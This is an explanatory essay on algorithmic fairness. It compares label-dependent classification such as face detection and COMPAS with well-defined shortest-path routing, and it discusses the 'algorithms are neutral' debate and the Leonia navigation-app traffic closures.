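# Algorithmic fairness in fuzzy classification and in well-defined optimisation: face detection and routing compared

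## What makes a task well defined, and what fairness measures assume

Algorithmic fairness is the study of when using an algorithm treats people fairly, and how to measure that. The philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists who work on it do not share a definition of fairness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* traces much of the literature to a dispute over COMPAS, a program that many US states and localities use in decisions about bail, sentences and parole. In 2016 the news site ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly marked Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants.

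COMPAS sorts people into categories, and people can dispute both the categories and the sorting. Other programs seem to leave less room for dispute. A route planner takes a map and returns a path, and anyone can check, given enough time, whether a shorter one exists. The output of a face detection program can't be checked in the same way, because somebody first had to decide which shapes count as faces. This difference affects what "error" and "bias" can mean in each case. The distinction isn't sharp, since people disagree about what a route planner should aim for, and most photographs of faces are unambiguous.

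### Tasks that come with a test

An optimisation problem has three parts. The instance is the data for a particular case, such as a road map with a length for every street, a starting point and a destination. The permitted solutions are the answers that obey the rules, which in this case are all unbroken chains of streets between the two points. The objective function gives each permitted solution a number, here the total length, and the algorithm looks for the solution with the lowest number, or the highest if the number represents something like profit. Once someone has fixed all three parts, calculation is enough to determine whether an answer is correct.

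A classification problem has an input, such as a photograph, and a label that the program must supply, such as "face" or "no face". Usually nobody writes down a rule for what a face is. Instead, people called annotators label many examples, and a learning algorithm adjusts the classifier until its outputs match their labels as closely as possible. The labels that count as correct, both in training and in later tests, are called ground truth. Training is itself an exact optimisation problem, with the amount of mismatch as its objective function. But it optimises agreement with the annotators, so whether the classifier learns to find faces depends on them.

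The classifier's last step involves another human choice. Égré (2026) explains in *Vagueness* that a typical image classifier computes a score for each category, turns the scores into probabilities and reports the most probable category. When there are only two categories, someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system reports a positive result. That choice depends partly on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

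In *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines* (1956), the computer scientist John McCarthy called a problem well defined if there is a test for proposed solutions. The test must confirm a correct solution in a finite number of steps, but it may either reject a wrong one or run forever. McCarthy treated the test as a function f that a machine can compute. Solving the problem means finding an input n for which f(n) equals the desired result r, which is the "inversion" in the title. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, the plan for the 1956 workshop that gave the field its name, contains the same definition.

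The definition does not require a method of finding the answer, but it does guarantee that a very bad one exists. That method is to test every candidate, switching between them so that a test that never ends cannot block the rest. McCarthy compared this to looking for a proof by reading through all possible English essays. McCarthy's 1982 *Commentary on "The inversion ..."* says that problem-solving methods that work backwards from the test alone did not seem promising even at the time.

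McCarthy's paper ends by narrowing the class of well-defined problems considerably, excluding those that have more or less satisfactory answers but no way to decide in a reasonable time whether the answer in hand could be improved. A delivery firm with thousands of parcels, a fleet of vans and a promised hour for each customer may face such a problem. Even if the instance, the rules and the objective function are exact, the firm may be unable to find out whether its plan is the best one, though it can always tell which of two plans is shorter. An exact objective function therefore guarantees a test for "better" but not a usable test for "best". Some problems, such as finding the shortest path through a road map, have both.

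In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon (1973) doubted that there is a line between well-structured and ill-structured problems. He listed six marks of a well-structured problem. The first is McCarthy's test, along with a mechanical way of applying it. The next three require a formal space that contains every state of the problem, every move between states and everything the solver might learn. The fifth, for problems about the outside world, is that the formal description matches that world with complete accuracy. The sixth is that all this takes only a practical amount of computation.

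Simon's example of an ill-structured problem is designing a house. The architect starts with no definite criterion for a good design, and no list of possible materials or structures could be complete. The plans also don't fully predict the building. Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs often leaked, for example, which he presumably did not intend. Simon argued that chess is ill structured too. "Best move" has an exact meaning in principle, but no player can compute it, so a chess program maximises a rough estimate of a position's worth and has to search again when the opponent does something unexpected. Simon concluded that the world hardly ever presents anyone with a well-structured problem, and that people create such problems when they prepare ill-structured ones for a solver.

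This description fits routing, which has a correct answer only after somebody decides what matters, such as length or travel time, and draws up a map that leaves things out. Routing and face detection still differ after this preparation. An answer to the prepared routing problem can be tested without further judgement, whereas an answer to the prepared face-detection problem can only be tested against the labels, each of which is a judgement. In what follows, a task is well defined if its statement contains a test of whether a proposed answer is correct, and fuzzy if it does not.

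### Unknown, vague and contested

People call a question fuzzy for different reasons, which need different remedies. Sometimes they lack a fact. Égré's example is the sentence "Mary has 11 siblings". A stranger may not know whether it is true, but counting settles it. Many classification tasks are like this. When a phone checks whether the person holding it is its owner, it may get the answer wrong, but there is a correct answer, and better cameras or software will reduce the errors.

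A vague category has clear members, clear non-members and borderline cases that no fact can settle. For example, measuring a 180-centimetre man to the millimetre does not settle whether he is tall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* distinguishes such cases from those that only look borderline because the method of inquiry is weak. In its example, a mother cannot tell by looking whether her son is obese. She can work out his body mass index, then consult a weight-for-height chart, and each step may resolve some of the doubt. The case is borderline in the full sense only if no possible inquiry would resolve the rest. She could set a cut-off, but that would replace the original question with a similar one that has an answer. Written guidelines for annotators often replace vague questions in this way.

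Epistemicists, of whom Timothy Williamson is the best known, reject this view. They hold that "tall" has a sharp boundary but that people cannot know where it is. If they are right, vagueness is a permanent kind of ignorance. This changes little for people who label data, because an annotator cannot look up the boundary on either view. Égré cites a 1978 experiment in which the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg asked people questions such as whether an elevator is a vehicle. People disagreed with one another, and the same people gave inconsistent answers.

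People also dispute the proper meaning of some words. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, compared two arguments about a picture. People who argue over whether it is painted in oils or tempera agree on what the words mean and need only examine the paint. If they argue over whether it is a work of art, they may agree on every detail of the paint and still disagree. Gallie also imagined a bowling championship with no points or judges, in which one team prizes speed, another accuracy and another spin, and each team's supporters call their own side the true champions. On Gallie's account, an essentially contested concept expresses approval of an achievement with several parts, which people can rank differently. New circumstances can always change what counts as doing it well. Each side also knows that the others use the word differently, and defends its own use against theirs.

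One objection is that the supporters mean different things by "champions" and would do better to say "fastest" or "most accurate". Gallie answered that the teams all learned the game from the same admired model and are all trying to live up to it, so they really do disagree about one thing. It is doubtful that this answer works for every case. Here, a category counts as contested if informed people dispute its proper meaning, often because they hold different values. It does not have to meet all of Gallie's conditions.

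A category can be both vague and contested. Gallie described contested concepts as persistently vague, and Égré notes that words such as "intelligent" leave open both which qualities matter and how much of them a person needs. The two still call for different responses. With a purely vague category, such as "face" when the picture shows a doll or a profile half hidden by a scarf, a designer can draw a line somewhere sensible and accept a little arbitrariness near it. Drawing a line through a contested category means taking a side in the dispute, however many annotators are hired.

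### The fairness formulas

Research on fairness in classification relies heavily on a few formulas that compare groups. In these formulas, Ŷ = 1 means that the classifier reports a positive result for a person, and Y = 1 means that the person's label is positive. The letters a and b stand for two groups, and the vertical bar means "among those for whom".

Equal selection rates: P(Ŷ = 1 | group a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | group b)

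Equal recall: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, group a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, group b)

Equal false positive rates: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, group a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, group b)

The first formula, which computer scientists also call demographic parity, requires only that the classifier select the same share of each group. Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of real positives that the system finds. The false positive rate is the share of real negatives that it wrongly marks as positive. (The Stanford entry on algorithmic fairness divides by the number of people predicted positive, which gives a different quantity.) Equal recall alone is called "equality of opportunity", and equal recall together with equal false positive rates is called "equalized odds". *Fairness Metrics* (2020) works through a classifier with a recall of 0.7 for one group and 0.4 for the other, and false positive rates of 0.2 and 0.4.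 It satisfies neither definition, because it misses a larger share of the second group's positives and wrongly marks a larger share of that group's negatives as positive.

Selection rates can be computed without ground-truth labels, by counting the classifier's decisions. Recall and false positive rates also depend on Y, which in practice is taken from those labels, including any faults they have. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) observes that papers on these measures often acknowledge that labels may be biased but rarely measure the bias.

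Errors in the labels can hide unequal recall. For example, two groups each contain 100 real positives, and the labels are correct for the first group but miss 20 positives in the second. A classifier that reproduces these labels exactly has a measured recall of 100% in both groups (100 out of 100 and 80 out of 80), but its real recall is 100% in the first group and 80% in the second. An auditor who has only the labels cannot detect this gap, because the 20 people the classifier misses are counted as correct negatives.

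Suppose further that each group has 1,000 members, and compare the copying classifier with one that is right about everybody.

| First group / second group | Copies the labels | Right about everybody |
|---|---|---|
| Measured recall | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Real recall | 100% / 80% | 100% / 100% |
| Measured false positive rate | 0% / 0% | 0% / 2.2% |
| Selection rate | 10% / 8% | 10% / 10% |

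The classifier that makes no mistakes scores worse in the audit. It finds the 20 people whom the labels missed, but the audit counts them as false positives (20 out of 920), so the system looks biased against the second group. An engineer who tuned it until the measured rates matched would be removing correct answers.

This particular fault does not affect equal recall, and *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) proves a related theorem. Under one model of label bias, a learner constrained to equal recall can train on the faulty labels and still find the best possible classifier, whereas equalized odds rules that classifier out. So a fairness formula computed on bad labels is sometimes better than no formula. But the theorem requires conditions under which the best classifier also has the lowest measured error among those with equal recall. These conditions fail in the example, where the copying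 classifier has equal measured recall and no measured error, and faulty labels do the most damage in cases like this, where a machine can learn the pattern of the faults.

Real data raise the same difficulty. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) examines how fairness measures on the COMPAS records would change if the records missed some white defendants who had reoffended. For each measure, some amount of hidden reoffending would close the gap between Black and white defendants, but that amount differed between measures. The records alone are not enough to determine how much there was. *Evaluating Fairness Metrics in the Presence of Dataset Bias* (2018) describes the resulting circularity, in which choosing a suitable measure of bias for a dataset requires first knowing the bias in the dataset.

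### Constructs and the labels that stand for them

In the example, the labels were wrong about 20 people, as if through carelessness, but often the trouble starts earlier, when somebody decides what to record. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) uses terms from the social sciences to describe this. A construct is what one wants to measure, such as a patient's need for care, and usually nobody can observe it directly. Operationalising a construct means choosing something observable to stand for it and making assumptions about how the two relate. Even measuring height requires assumptions. Shoes may or may not count, and the standing height of someone who uses a wheelchair may be the wrong figure for a kitchen designer. Errors can also differ between groups. Men and women both overstate their height on dating sites, but men do it more often and by more.

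Jacobs and Wallach's most telling example comes from American health care and draws on a study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues. Hospitals used models to find the patients who would benefit most from extra support, and assumed these were the patients with the greatest needs. Many of the models predicted cost instead of need, because past costs are on file and future costs are easy to check. But a patient's costs depend on access to care as well as on illness. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black and white patients with similar needs had very different costs. Only 18% of the patients one such model selected were Black. A model like this could predict next year's costs perfectly and still choose the wrong patients, and the usual machine learning test, accuracy on new data, would not reveal the problem.

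Jacobs and Wallach offer two groups of checks, for reliability and validity. A measurement is reliable if it repeats when the construct has not changed. A model of teacher effectiveness scored a New York teacher with 26 years' experience 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, and it is hard to believe that the teaching improved that much. A measurement is valid if it captures the construct, and validity has seven varieties, all matters of degree. One of them, agreement with other measures of the same thing, can mislead. COMPAS defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, and arrests depend on where the police patrol. Another score built on arrests would probably agree with COMPAS and wrongly seem to confirm it.

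These checks remain uncommon. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) applied Jacobs and Wallach's scheme to language models used as judges, but *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) reported that construct validity had still received limited attention in evaluating AI systems.

Fairness is also a construct, and Jacobs and Wallach consider it essentially contested in Gallie's sense. They cite the COMPAS dispute as evidence. ProPublica found that error rates differed between Black and white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, answered that a high-risk score meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. A score is calibrated if, among the people who receive it, the same share turns out positive in every group. When base rates differ, meaning that a larger share of one group is actually positive, no imperfect score can be calibrated and also have equal recall and equal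 false positive rates.

Jacobs and Wallach take this to show that the two sides were defending different ideas of fairness, and that the mathematics hid a choice of values from the people it affected. That seems right but incomplete, because their own paper also notes that both sides counted arrests. If the police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, then ProPublica's error rates and Northpointe's probabilities are both wrong, and agreeing about values would not correct either.

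In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) discuss how to reason about a construct that nobody can see. They describe a decision as passing through three spaces. In college admissions, the construct space holds what the college cares about, such as an applicant's grit. The observed space holds what it can record, such as a score on a questionnaire about grit, and the decision space holds the outcome. They define a decision process as fair if any two people who are close in the construct space are also close in the decision space. The college sees only the observed space, so it cannot check this without an assumption about how the observed space differs from the construct space.

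They set out two candidate assumptions. "What you see is what you get" assumes that observation changes the distance between any two people by at most a small amount. A college that treats similar records similarly then also treats similar people similarly, up to a bounded error. A yes-or-no decision breaks this guarantee, because some nearly identical applicants will fall on opposite sides of the cutoff. "We're all equal" assumes instead that the groups have nearly the same distribution in the construct space, so any large difference between their records comes from how the records were made. Under that assumption, a rule that makes the groups' outcomes similar is free of discrimination. But if the groups do differ in the construct space, the same rule disadvantages the group that is better at the task.

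Friedler and colleagues wrote about the features used in a decision, but the same choice of assumption arises with labels. In the example above, an auditor sees 100 labelled positives in one group and 80 in the other. If what she sees is what she gets, the second group has fewer positives and the copying classifier is faultless. If the groups are equal, 20 people in the second group were wrongly labelled negative. One of the repairs in *Recovering from Biased Data* implicitly assumes the groups are equal, because it estimates how many positive labels are missing by comparing the two groups' shares of positives. The auditor can't tell from the labels which assumption is true. She would need other evidence, such as a fresh examination of people with negative labels, and that helps only if the category is clear enough for the new examination to establish who was missed.

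## Shortest-path algorithms and the claim that algorithms are neutral

A route planner is easier to audit, because the map and the weights assigned to its roads are enough to show whether an answer is right. The standard method for finding the route with the lowest total weight is Dijkstra's algorithm, which the Dutch programmer Edsger Dijkstra devised in 1956. In *An Interview With Edsger W. Dijkstra* (Frana and Misa, 2010), he recalled that he needed a problem for the public demonstration of a new computer in Amsterdam, and that people who knew no mathematics had to understand both the problem and the answer. He chose the shortest route between two Dutch cities, on a simplified map of 64 cities, and worked out the method in about twenty minutes on a café terrace. His algorithm is about the strongest example supporting the claim that algorithms are neutral because they are mathematics.

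### Dijkstra's algorithm on a small map

A driver wants to get from S to T, and there are two junctions on the way, A and B. All the roads are one-way. S to A takes 4 minutes, S to B takes 1, B to A takes 2, A to T takes 1 and B to T takes 5.

For every junction it has reached, the algorithm stores the length of the shortest route found so far. It then repeats two steps from Dijkstra's (1959) *A Note on Two Problems in Connexion with Graphs*. First, it settles the unsettled junction with the smallest stored length, which makes that length final. Then it follows each road out of that junction and checks whether this gives a shorter route to the junction at the other end. If so, the new route replaces the old one. The algorithm stops when it settles the destination.

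| Junction settled | Best route to A | Best route to B | Best route to T |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, at cost 0 | 4, direct | 1, direct | none yet |
| B, at cost 1 | 3, through B | final | 6, through B |
| A, at cost 3 | final | final | 4, through B and A |
| T, at cost 4 | final | final | final |

The shortest path is S-B-A-T, with a total weight of 4. On a map this small, anyone can confirm it by listing the other routes, S-A-T at 5 and S-B-T at 6. A real road map has far too many routes to list, so the algorithm needs a proof of correctness.

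The proof relies on two facts. The first is that every prefix (initial part) of a cheapest route is itself a cheapest route. If a route from S to A cost less than 3, the driver could take it, continue to T and arrive for less than 4, contradicting the claim that 4 is the minimum. *Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (Bellenguez, Brauner and colleagues, 2025) gives the general version. Let P be a cheapest route that passes through a junction x, let P[x] be the part of P up to x, and let Q be any other route to x. Replacing P[x] with Q gives a route of cost |P| − |P[x]| + |Q|. This can't be less than |P|, so |Q| is at least |P[x]|. The algorithm can therefore keep one route to each junction and discard the rest.

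The other fact is that no road has a negative weight. When the algorithm settles B at 1, any rival route to B would first have to pass through some other unsettled junction. The total to reach any of those junctions is already at least 1, and driving further can't reduce it. A negative weight would break this step, so maps that contain one need a slower method.

### What counts as a wrong answer

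Suppose a faulty program reports costs of 1 for B, 4 for A and 5 for T. The auditor does not have to solve the problem again to catch the mistake. Shokry, Elmasry and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Shortest Paths in Linear Time*, describe a check that needs only one pass over the map. If D(v) is the reported cost of reaching junction v, three conditions must hold:

- D(S) = 0.
- For every road from u to v, D(v) ≤ D(u) + the cost of that road.
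- Every junction that a driver can reach has a route from S along which the two sides of that inequality are equal.

The program must also report an infinite cost for any junction that can't be reached. In the faulty report, the road from B to A breaks the second condition because 1 + 2 is less than 4, which shows that the program missed the route to A through B. A report that gave too low a cost for T, such as 3, with the other costs correct, would satisfy the second condition but not the third, because the roads into T give 4 and 6. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) presents a checking program and a computer-verified proof that the checker is sound.

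A shortest-path algorithm's answer is wrong if a shorter route exists, and somebody can show the error by producing that route. A person who disputes a face detector's classification of a photograph of a doll has no comparable proof to offer.

The choice of method hardly matters either, because the algorithms described here all find the same shortest distances. Dijkstra's algorithm settles junctions in order of their distance from the start, so it has to sort them, which takes time. For a map with n junctions and m roads, its best versions take time proportional to m + n log n in the worst case. Duan, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Sorting Barrier for Directed Single-Source Shortest Paths*, avoid the full sort with an algorithm that takes time proportional to m(log n)^(2/3), which is less on large maps with few roads per junction. Roditty and Kadria (2026), in *A Faster Undirected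 Single-Source Shortest Path Algorithm*, have since sped up the search on maps where every road runs both ways and counts as equally long in each direction.

### The judgement in the costs

Now suppose the road from B to A passes a school, and the city adds a charge of 2, raising the road's cost to 4. The algorithm still settles B at 1. Reaching A through B would now cost 5, so the algorithm keeps the direct road from S, which costs 4. It first finds a route to T through B at cost 6, then a cheaper one through A at cost 5, and it returns S-A-T. The program is unchanged, and each of its two answers is correct for the costs it was given.

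The change is in how many minutes of a driver's time a quieter school street is worth. On this map, a charge above 1 diverts the driver and a charge below 1 has no effect on the route. A charge of zero is also a valuation, although the person who leaves it at zero may not think of it that way. *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025), a textbook, allows the cost of a road to be time, money, a mixture of the two or any other disadvantage that adds up along a route. But a rule that no street should carry more than its share of the traffic can't be expressed as a fixed charge on a road, because whether a street has had its share depends on where other people drive.

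At a charge of exactly 1, S-A-T and S-B-A-T both cost 5, so the algorithm needs another way to choose between them. Roditty and Kadria, who need a tie-breaking rule for technical reasons, choose the route with fewer roads, here S-A-T. If the routes also have the same number of roads, the rule is to compare arbitrary numbers that the programmer has given to the junctions. Breaking ties is the only choice that the costs leave to the algorithm. It is normally harmless, but a route planner that broke every tie in the same way would send all drivers with the same tied routes down the same street.

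*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a system that learns a cost for each road from Google Maps users' trips, instead of relying on engineers to set the costs by hand. An ordinary search then finds the best route. The study scored each method by how often its route exactly matched the one a driver had taken. Worldwide, routes chosen by travel time alone matched 39% of the time. Adding penalties designed by hand raised this to 43%, and the learned costs reached 50%.

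According to a footnote in the same study, this kind of learning reduces to classification, with every possible route as a category and the driver's actual route as the label. A modern route planner can therefore contain a classifier of sorts, which makes routing less different from face detection than the small map suggests. The labels also have familiar weaknesses. Different sets of costs can explain the same trips, so the trips alone do not determine which set is right. The data came from people using the app's navigation, some of whom were presumably following its earlier suggestions. The labels record only drivers' preferences, not those of people living beside the road.

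### Travel times that change with the hour

In practice, the time it takes to drive from u to v depends on when the driver leaves u, so we write it as c(uv, t) for a departure at time t. Dijkstra's algorithm can fail if it is adapted in the obvious way, by looking up each road's travel time at the moment the driver would reach it. Bellenguez and colleagues give a counterexample that carries over to the map above, without the school charge.

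Suppose the road from A to T takes 10 minutes for anyone who enters it before minute 4, and 1 minute for everyone else. The fastest route to A, through B, gets the driver there at minute 3, so continuing to T would take until minute 13. A driver who took the slower direct road to A would get there at minute 4 and reach T at minute 5. But the algorithm has already discarded the slower route to A, so it returns S-B-T, which reaches T at minute 6. The prefix fact no longer holds, because the fastest route to T begins with a route to A that is not the fastest.

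On this road, a driver who reached A at minute 3 would arrive eight minutes sooner by waiting there for a minute. Ordinary roads rarely behave like that, since a car that sets off later would have to overtake the ones in front. If setting off later never means arriving earlier, a property that engineers call "first in, first out", the proof holds again, and *Route Planning in Transportation Networks* (2015) confirms that Dijkstra's algorithm works. Without that property the problem is NP-hard, which in practice means that nobody knows a method that stays fast on every large map. Bellenguez and colleagues describe an exact method that copies each junction for each time at which a driver might arrive, but the number of copies can become enormous.

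*Route Planning in Transportation Networks* reports that the problem is also NP-hard when travel times vary and the planner minimises travel time plus a fixed charge, such as a toll. One driver may pay a toll and reach a junction early, while another avoids the toll and arrives late. Either could turn out to be on the better route, so storing a single figure for each junction no longer works. Approximate methods make negligible errors in practice, but a planner that uses them may be unable to show that its route is the best, like the delivery firm with its thousands of parcels.

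### A correct answer to the wrong problem

A route planner works from a map that somebody drew and travel times that somebody predicted, and the proof covers neither. If roadworks lengthen the drive from B to A to 4 minutes but the planner's data still list it as 2, the planner will return S-B-A-T with a total time of 4 minutes. That answer will pass all of Shokry and colleagues' checks, but the driver will spend 6 minutes on a trip that would have taken 5 by S-A-T.

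Errors like this may be larger in some parts of a city than in others. In *FairTP*, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024) found that a traffic prediction model for Hong Kong performed notably worse in areas with few traffic sensors. They are mainly concerned with the decisions that transport authorities base on such predictions, but a route planner that used the predictions would have the same errors. One of their measures of unfairness is the difference between two areas' average percentage errors. Computing it requires no human labelling, because the predictions can be compared with later traffic measurements. However, it leaves out errors on roads without sensors, and Xia and colleagues point out that training a model to reduce the difference may just make the good predictions worse. Their own system is still trained to reduce the difference, but it also gets extra training on the sensors where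 its predictions have been poor.

People sometimes corrupt the data on purpose. Bellenguez and colleagues mention that towns can change a road's official category so that navigation software avoids it.

All of these are factual errors that someone could correct with a stopwatch or a survey, but measurement can't determine whether the school charge should be 2.

### "Driven by math"

In January 2019 Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, newly elected to the US Congress, spoke about facial recognition at an event honouring Martin Luther King. She said that such algorithms "always have these racial inequities" because human beings make them, and that "if you don't fix the bias, then you're just automating the bias" (quoted in Live Science's *Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez Says Algorithms Can Be Racist. Here's Why She's Right*). Ryan Saavedra, a writer for the conservative site The Daily Wire, mocked her on Twitter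 for claiming "that algorithms, which are driven by math, are racist". Media Matters, a group hostile to The Daily Wire, reproduces the tweet in *What The Daily Wire gets wrong (and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez gets right)* and points out that Saavedra had himself called for oversight of Facebook's algorithms the year before.

The tweet relies on a common argument that algorithms are mathematics, mathematics can't be biased, and so algorithms can't be biased. Academics have defended versions of it. The blog post *Retired computer science professor argues that decisions are being made by algorithms* (2020) discusses the computer scientist Pedro Domingos's phrase "mathematically incapable of bias". The post agrees with Domingos that "debiasing" an algorithm is an intervention like any other and can make matters worse, but it finds no reason to share his confidence in the algorithms already used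 to score borrowers and inform parole decisions.

Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, answered Saavedra in an Ars Technica op-ed on 25 January 2019, *Yes, "algorithms" can be biased. Here's why*. Bellovin mainly argues that the word "algorithm" has two meanings. The dictionary defines it as a step-by-step procedure for solving a problem, but in public debate it usually means a program that has learned from training data. If those data are biased, its output will be too. Amazon's experimental program for screening job applicants learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's", although nobody at Amazon had programmed it to prefer men. Bellovin concedes that the people such systems replace are biased too, but he wants stricter standards for computers because people trust their output too readily and computers can make mistakes much faster.

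According to this reply, the bias comes from the data. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, took the same view in 2020, after a program that sharpens blurred photographs turned one of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man. LeCun wrote that machine learning systems are biased when the data are biased, and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African.

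The philosopher Catherine Stinson disputes the claim that algorithms are neutral in *Fuck the Algorithm* (2022), a manuscript that appeared online in 2025. The title comes from a slogan of British students protesting against their computed exam grades. Stinson asks whether algorithms themselves can be biased. The answer is trivially no if "algorithm" means pure mathematics, and trivially yes if it means a whole system used by a police force or a company. Stinson prefers a definition in between, a set of rules for a particular task, under which the same rules may be fair for one task and unfair for another.

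Stinson's simplest example is alphabetical order. In 2020 school boards around Toronto used it to assign pupils to online classes and then ran short of teachers. Children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for lessons. Stinson also once supervised an exam in a room for the end of the alphabet, where nearly all the candidates were Asian. They had the same desks and lighting as everyone else, so nobody lost anything. Correcting the data would not have helped the Toronto children, since their names were accurate. (Breaking ties by junction number would be open to the same complaint if the numbers happened to follow the boundaries of neighbourhoods.)

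The k-means algorithm is an example closer to routing. It sorts data points into k groups by placing k centres so that the total distance from the points to their nearest centres is as small as possible. When k is two and the data contain a large, spread-out population and a small one far away, the best solution can put both centres in the large population. As with the school charge, the data stay the same, but changing the objective function to take account of both populations gives each its own centre.

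### Where the argument breaks

The argument that a program's result is unbiased because the program is mathematics depends on the premise that the mathematics makes the result the right answer to the question. For Dijkstra's algorithm, this has been proven for fixed costs with none below zero, so nobody's attitudes can affect the route once the costs are set. The premise fails for a learned classifier such as a face detector. The detector also consists of mathematics, mostly multiplication and addition, but no theorem connects its output to the presence of a face. Mathematics can establish only how well the output matches people's labels.

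In both cases, it does not follow that a correct answer is unbiased. A city could put the charge of 2 on every road through its rich districts and on none through its poor ones. Dijkstra's algorithm would then return provably cheapest routes that discriminated against the poor districts.

Ocasio-Cortez's reasoning doesn't hold for every algorithm either. A human also made Dijkstra's algorithm, but it carries no racial assumptions. Her explanation does apply to the edge weights and the labels, and to much of what goes into a classifier, which is what she was talking about.

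The two kinds of task also differ in a way that bears on the dispute between LeCun and Stinson. Replacing Dijkstra's algorithm with Duan and colleagues' faster one on the same map does not change the length of any shortest path, but replacing a classifier's training method may change which people it misclassifies, even with the same data. Suppose that a correctly labelled dataset contains 900 faces from one group and 100 from another, in proportion to the population. One model classifies 95% of the first group and 60% of the second correctly, while another classifies 90% of each correctly. A developer who selects for average accuracy will choose the first model, which scores 91.5% against 90%. Stinson calls this a choice that favours majorities, and the data do not seem to be at fault.

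A defender of neutrality could answer that the objective is part of the task, not the algorithm, which would make k-means as neutral as Dijkstra's method. This is partly a dispute about terminology, and it does no harm as long as someone is accountable for the objective. The argument is less convincing for neural networks, because their developers also choose the architecture and training settings, which are not part of the task statement but can still affect who gets misclassified.

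Bellenguez and colleagues write that even shortest-path algorithms are not "morally" neutral. Their evidence concerns navigation apps rather than the mathematics. Dijkstra's problem has a single traveller, whose trip does not affect travel times. An app solves this problem for thousands of drivers at once, who together lengthen the travel times it relied on and bring traffic to the streets of people who are not using it. The proof that Dijkstra's algorithm finds a shortest path for one traveller does not justify the decision to use it to direct a city's traffic.

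## Navigation apps and the streets they send traffic through

When an app's advice changes travel times, giving each driver the best route can leave all of them no better off. A standard example that goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou shows this with just two roads.

### Pigou's two roads

Suppose many drivers travel from the same suburb to the same city every morning. The highway always takes 60 minutes. The road through a small town takes 60 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers who use it, so it takes 15 minutes if a quarter of them use it and 60 if they all do.

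The town road is faster as long as anybody is on the highway, so an app that recommends each driver's fastest route will recommend the town road. Drivers keep switching until they are all on it, and it then takes 60 minutes. Nobody can now save time by changing roads, so the app's advice is correct for every driver, but the trip takes them all as long as it would if the town road didn't exist.

Somebody who could assign drivers to roads would do better. If x is the share on the town road, the average trip in minutes is

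60(1 − x) + 60x · x = 60(1 − x + x²)

The average travel time is lowest, at 45 minutes, when half the drivers take the highway and half take the town road. But the drivers on the highway then spend 60 minutes, while those on the town road spend 30.

When half the drivers are on the town road, one more driver spends 30 minutes on it. She also slows everybody else there slightly, and those delays add up to another 30 minutes. *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* defines an externality as a cost or benefit that one person's decision imposes on someone who had no say in it. The textbook remedy is a toll equal to the externality. A toll worth 30 minutes of a driver's time makes the two roads equally attractive when half the drivers are on each. Each driver's travel time and toll then add up to the equivalent of 60 minutes, the same as without the toll, so drivers gain only if the authority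 spends the revenue on something they want.

So far the calculation includes only drivers. It leaves out the people who live along the town road, who have to put up with the traffic whether or not they drive. Suppose their trouble is worth 30 minutes for each driver who passes. Adding 30x to the average moves the best share of drivers on the town road from a half to a quarter, and if the trouble is worth 60 minutes, the best share is zero. Traffic counts can't determine how many minutes the trouble is worth. If the homes were beside the highway instead, going from selfish choice to the best average for drivers would send half the traffic past people who previously had none.

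### Leonia, New Jersey

Leonia is a borough of about 9,200 people some two miles from the George Washington Bridge, which leads into New York City and carries more than 140,000 vehicles a day (Associated Press, *Town beset by traffic via navigation apps closes off streets*). Drivers had cut through Leonia for decades to avoid the queue on the turnpike (WNYC, *New Jersey Suburb Will Make Road Closure Warnings 'Less Foreboding'*, 2018). Borough officials said that navigation apps such as Waze, which Google owns, had made the problem far worse. The mayor, Judah Zeigler, said that about 4,000 cars used to enter the town during the morning and evening rush hours, and that the number now reached 12,000 when there was trouble at the bridge (Buffalo Toronto Public Media, *New Jersey Town Restricts Streets From Commuters To Stop Waze Traffic Nightmare*, 2018). One resident said she sometimes needed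 10 or 15 minutes to back out of her driveway.

In January 2018 the borough closed about 60 side streets to non-residents during commuting hours and left three main roads open. Residents hung yellow tags in their cars, and other drivers without business in the town risked a $200 fine. The police issued no fines, and the borough's attorney later told News 12 New Jersey that Leonia had never enforced the rule. The closures still seem to have worked, at least partly because the apps changed their maps. Zeigler said the companies would remove a street from their algorithms only if it had restricted access, and the police chief said Waze had updated its app to show the closures. By May, through traffic had moved back to the main roads, according to Buffalo Toronto Public Media.

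The closures caused problems for other people. Local shops complained that they were losing customers, and the borough promised less forbidding signs. Jacqueline Rosa, a lawyer who drove home through Leonia to nearby Edgewater, sued. She argued that the closures were pushing traffic into neighbouring towns, and that if every town did the same, everybody would have to use a highway to get anywhere. The town of Weehawken had already brought in similar restrictions.

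The state's Department of Transportation joined the case and won it in August 2018. The judge ruled on the narrow ground that the borough had not obtained the department's approval for rules that affected Grand Avenue, a state road (Bariso, 2018, *Rosa v. Borough of Leonia*). Leonia asked the court to strike out only the restrictions on streets near Grand Avenue, but the judge threw out all of them. News 12 New Jersey reported that he also ordered the borough to tell the navigation apps that the streets were open.

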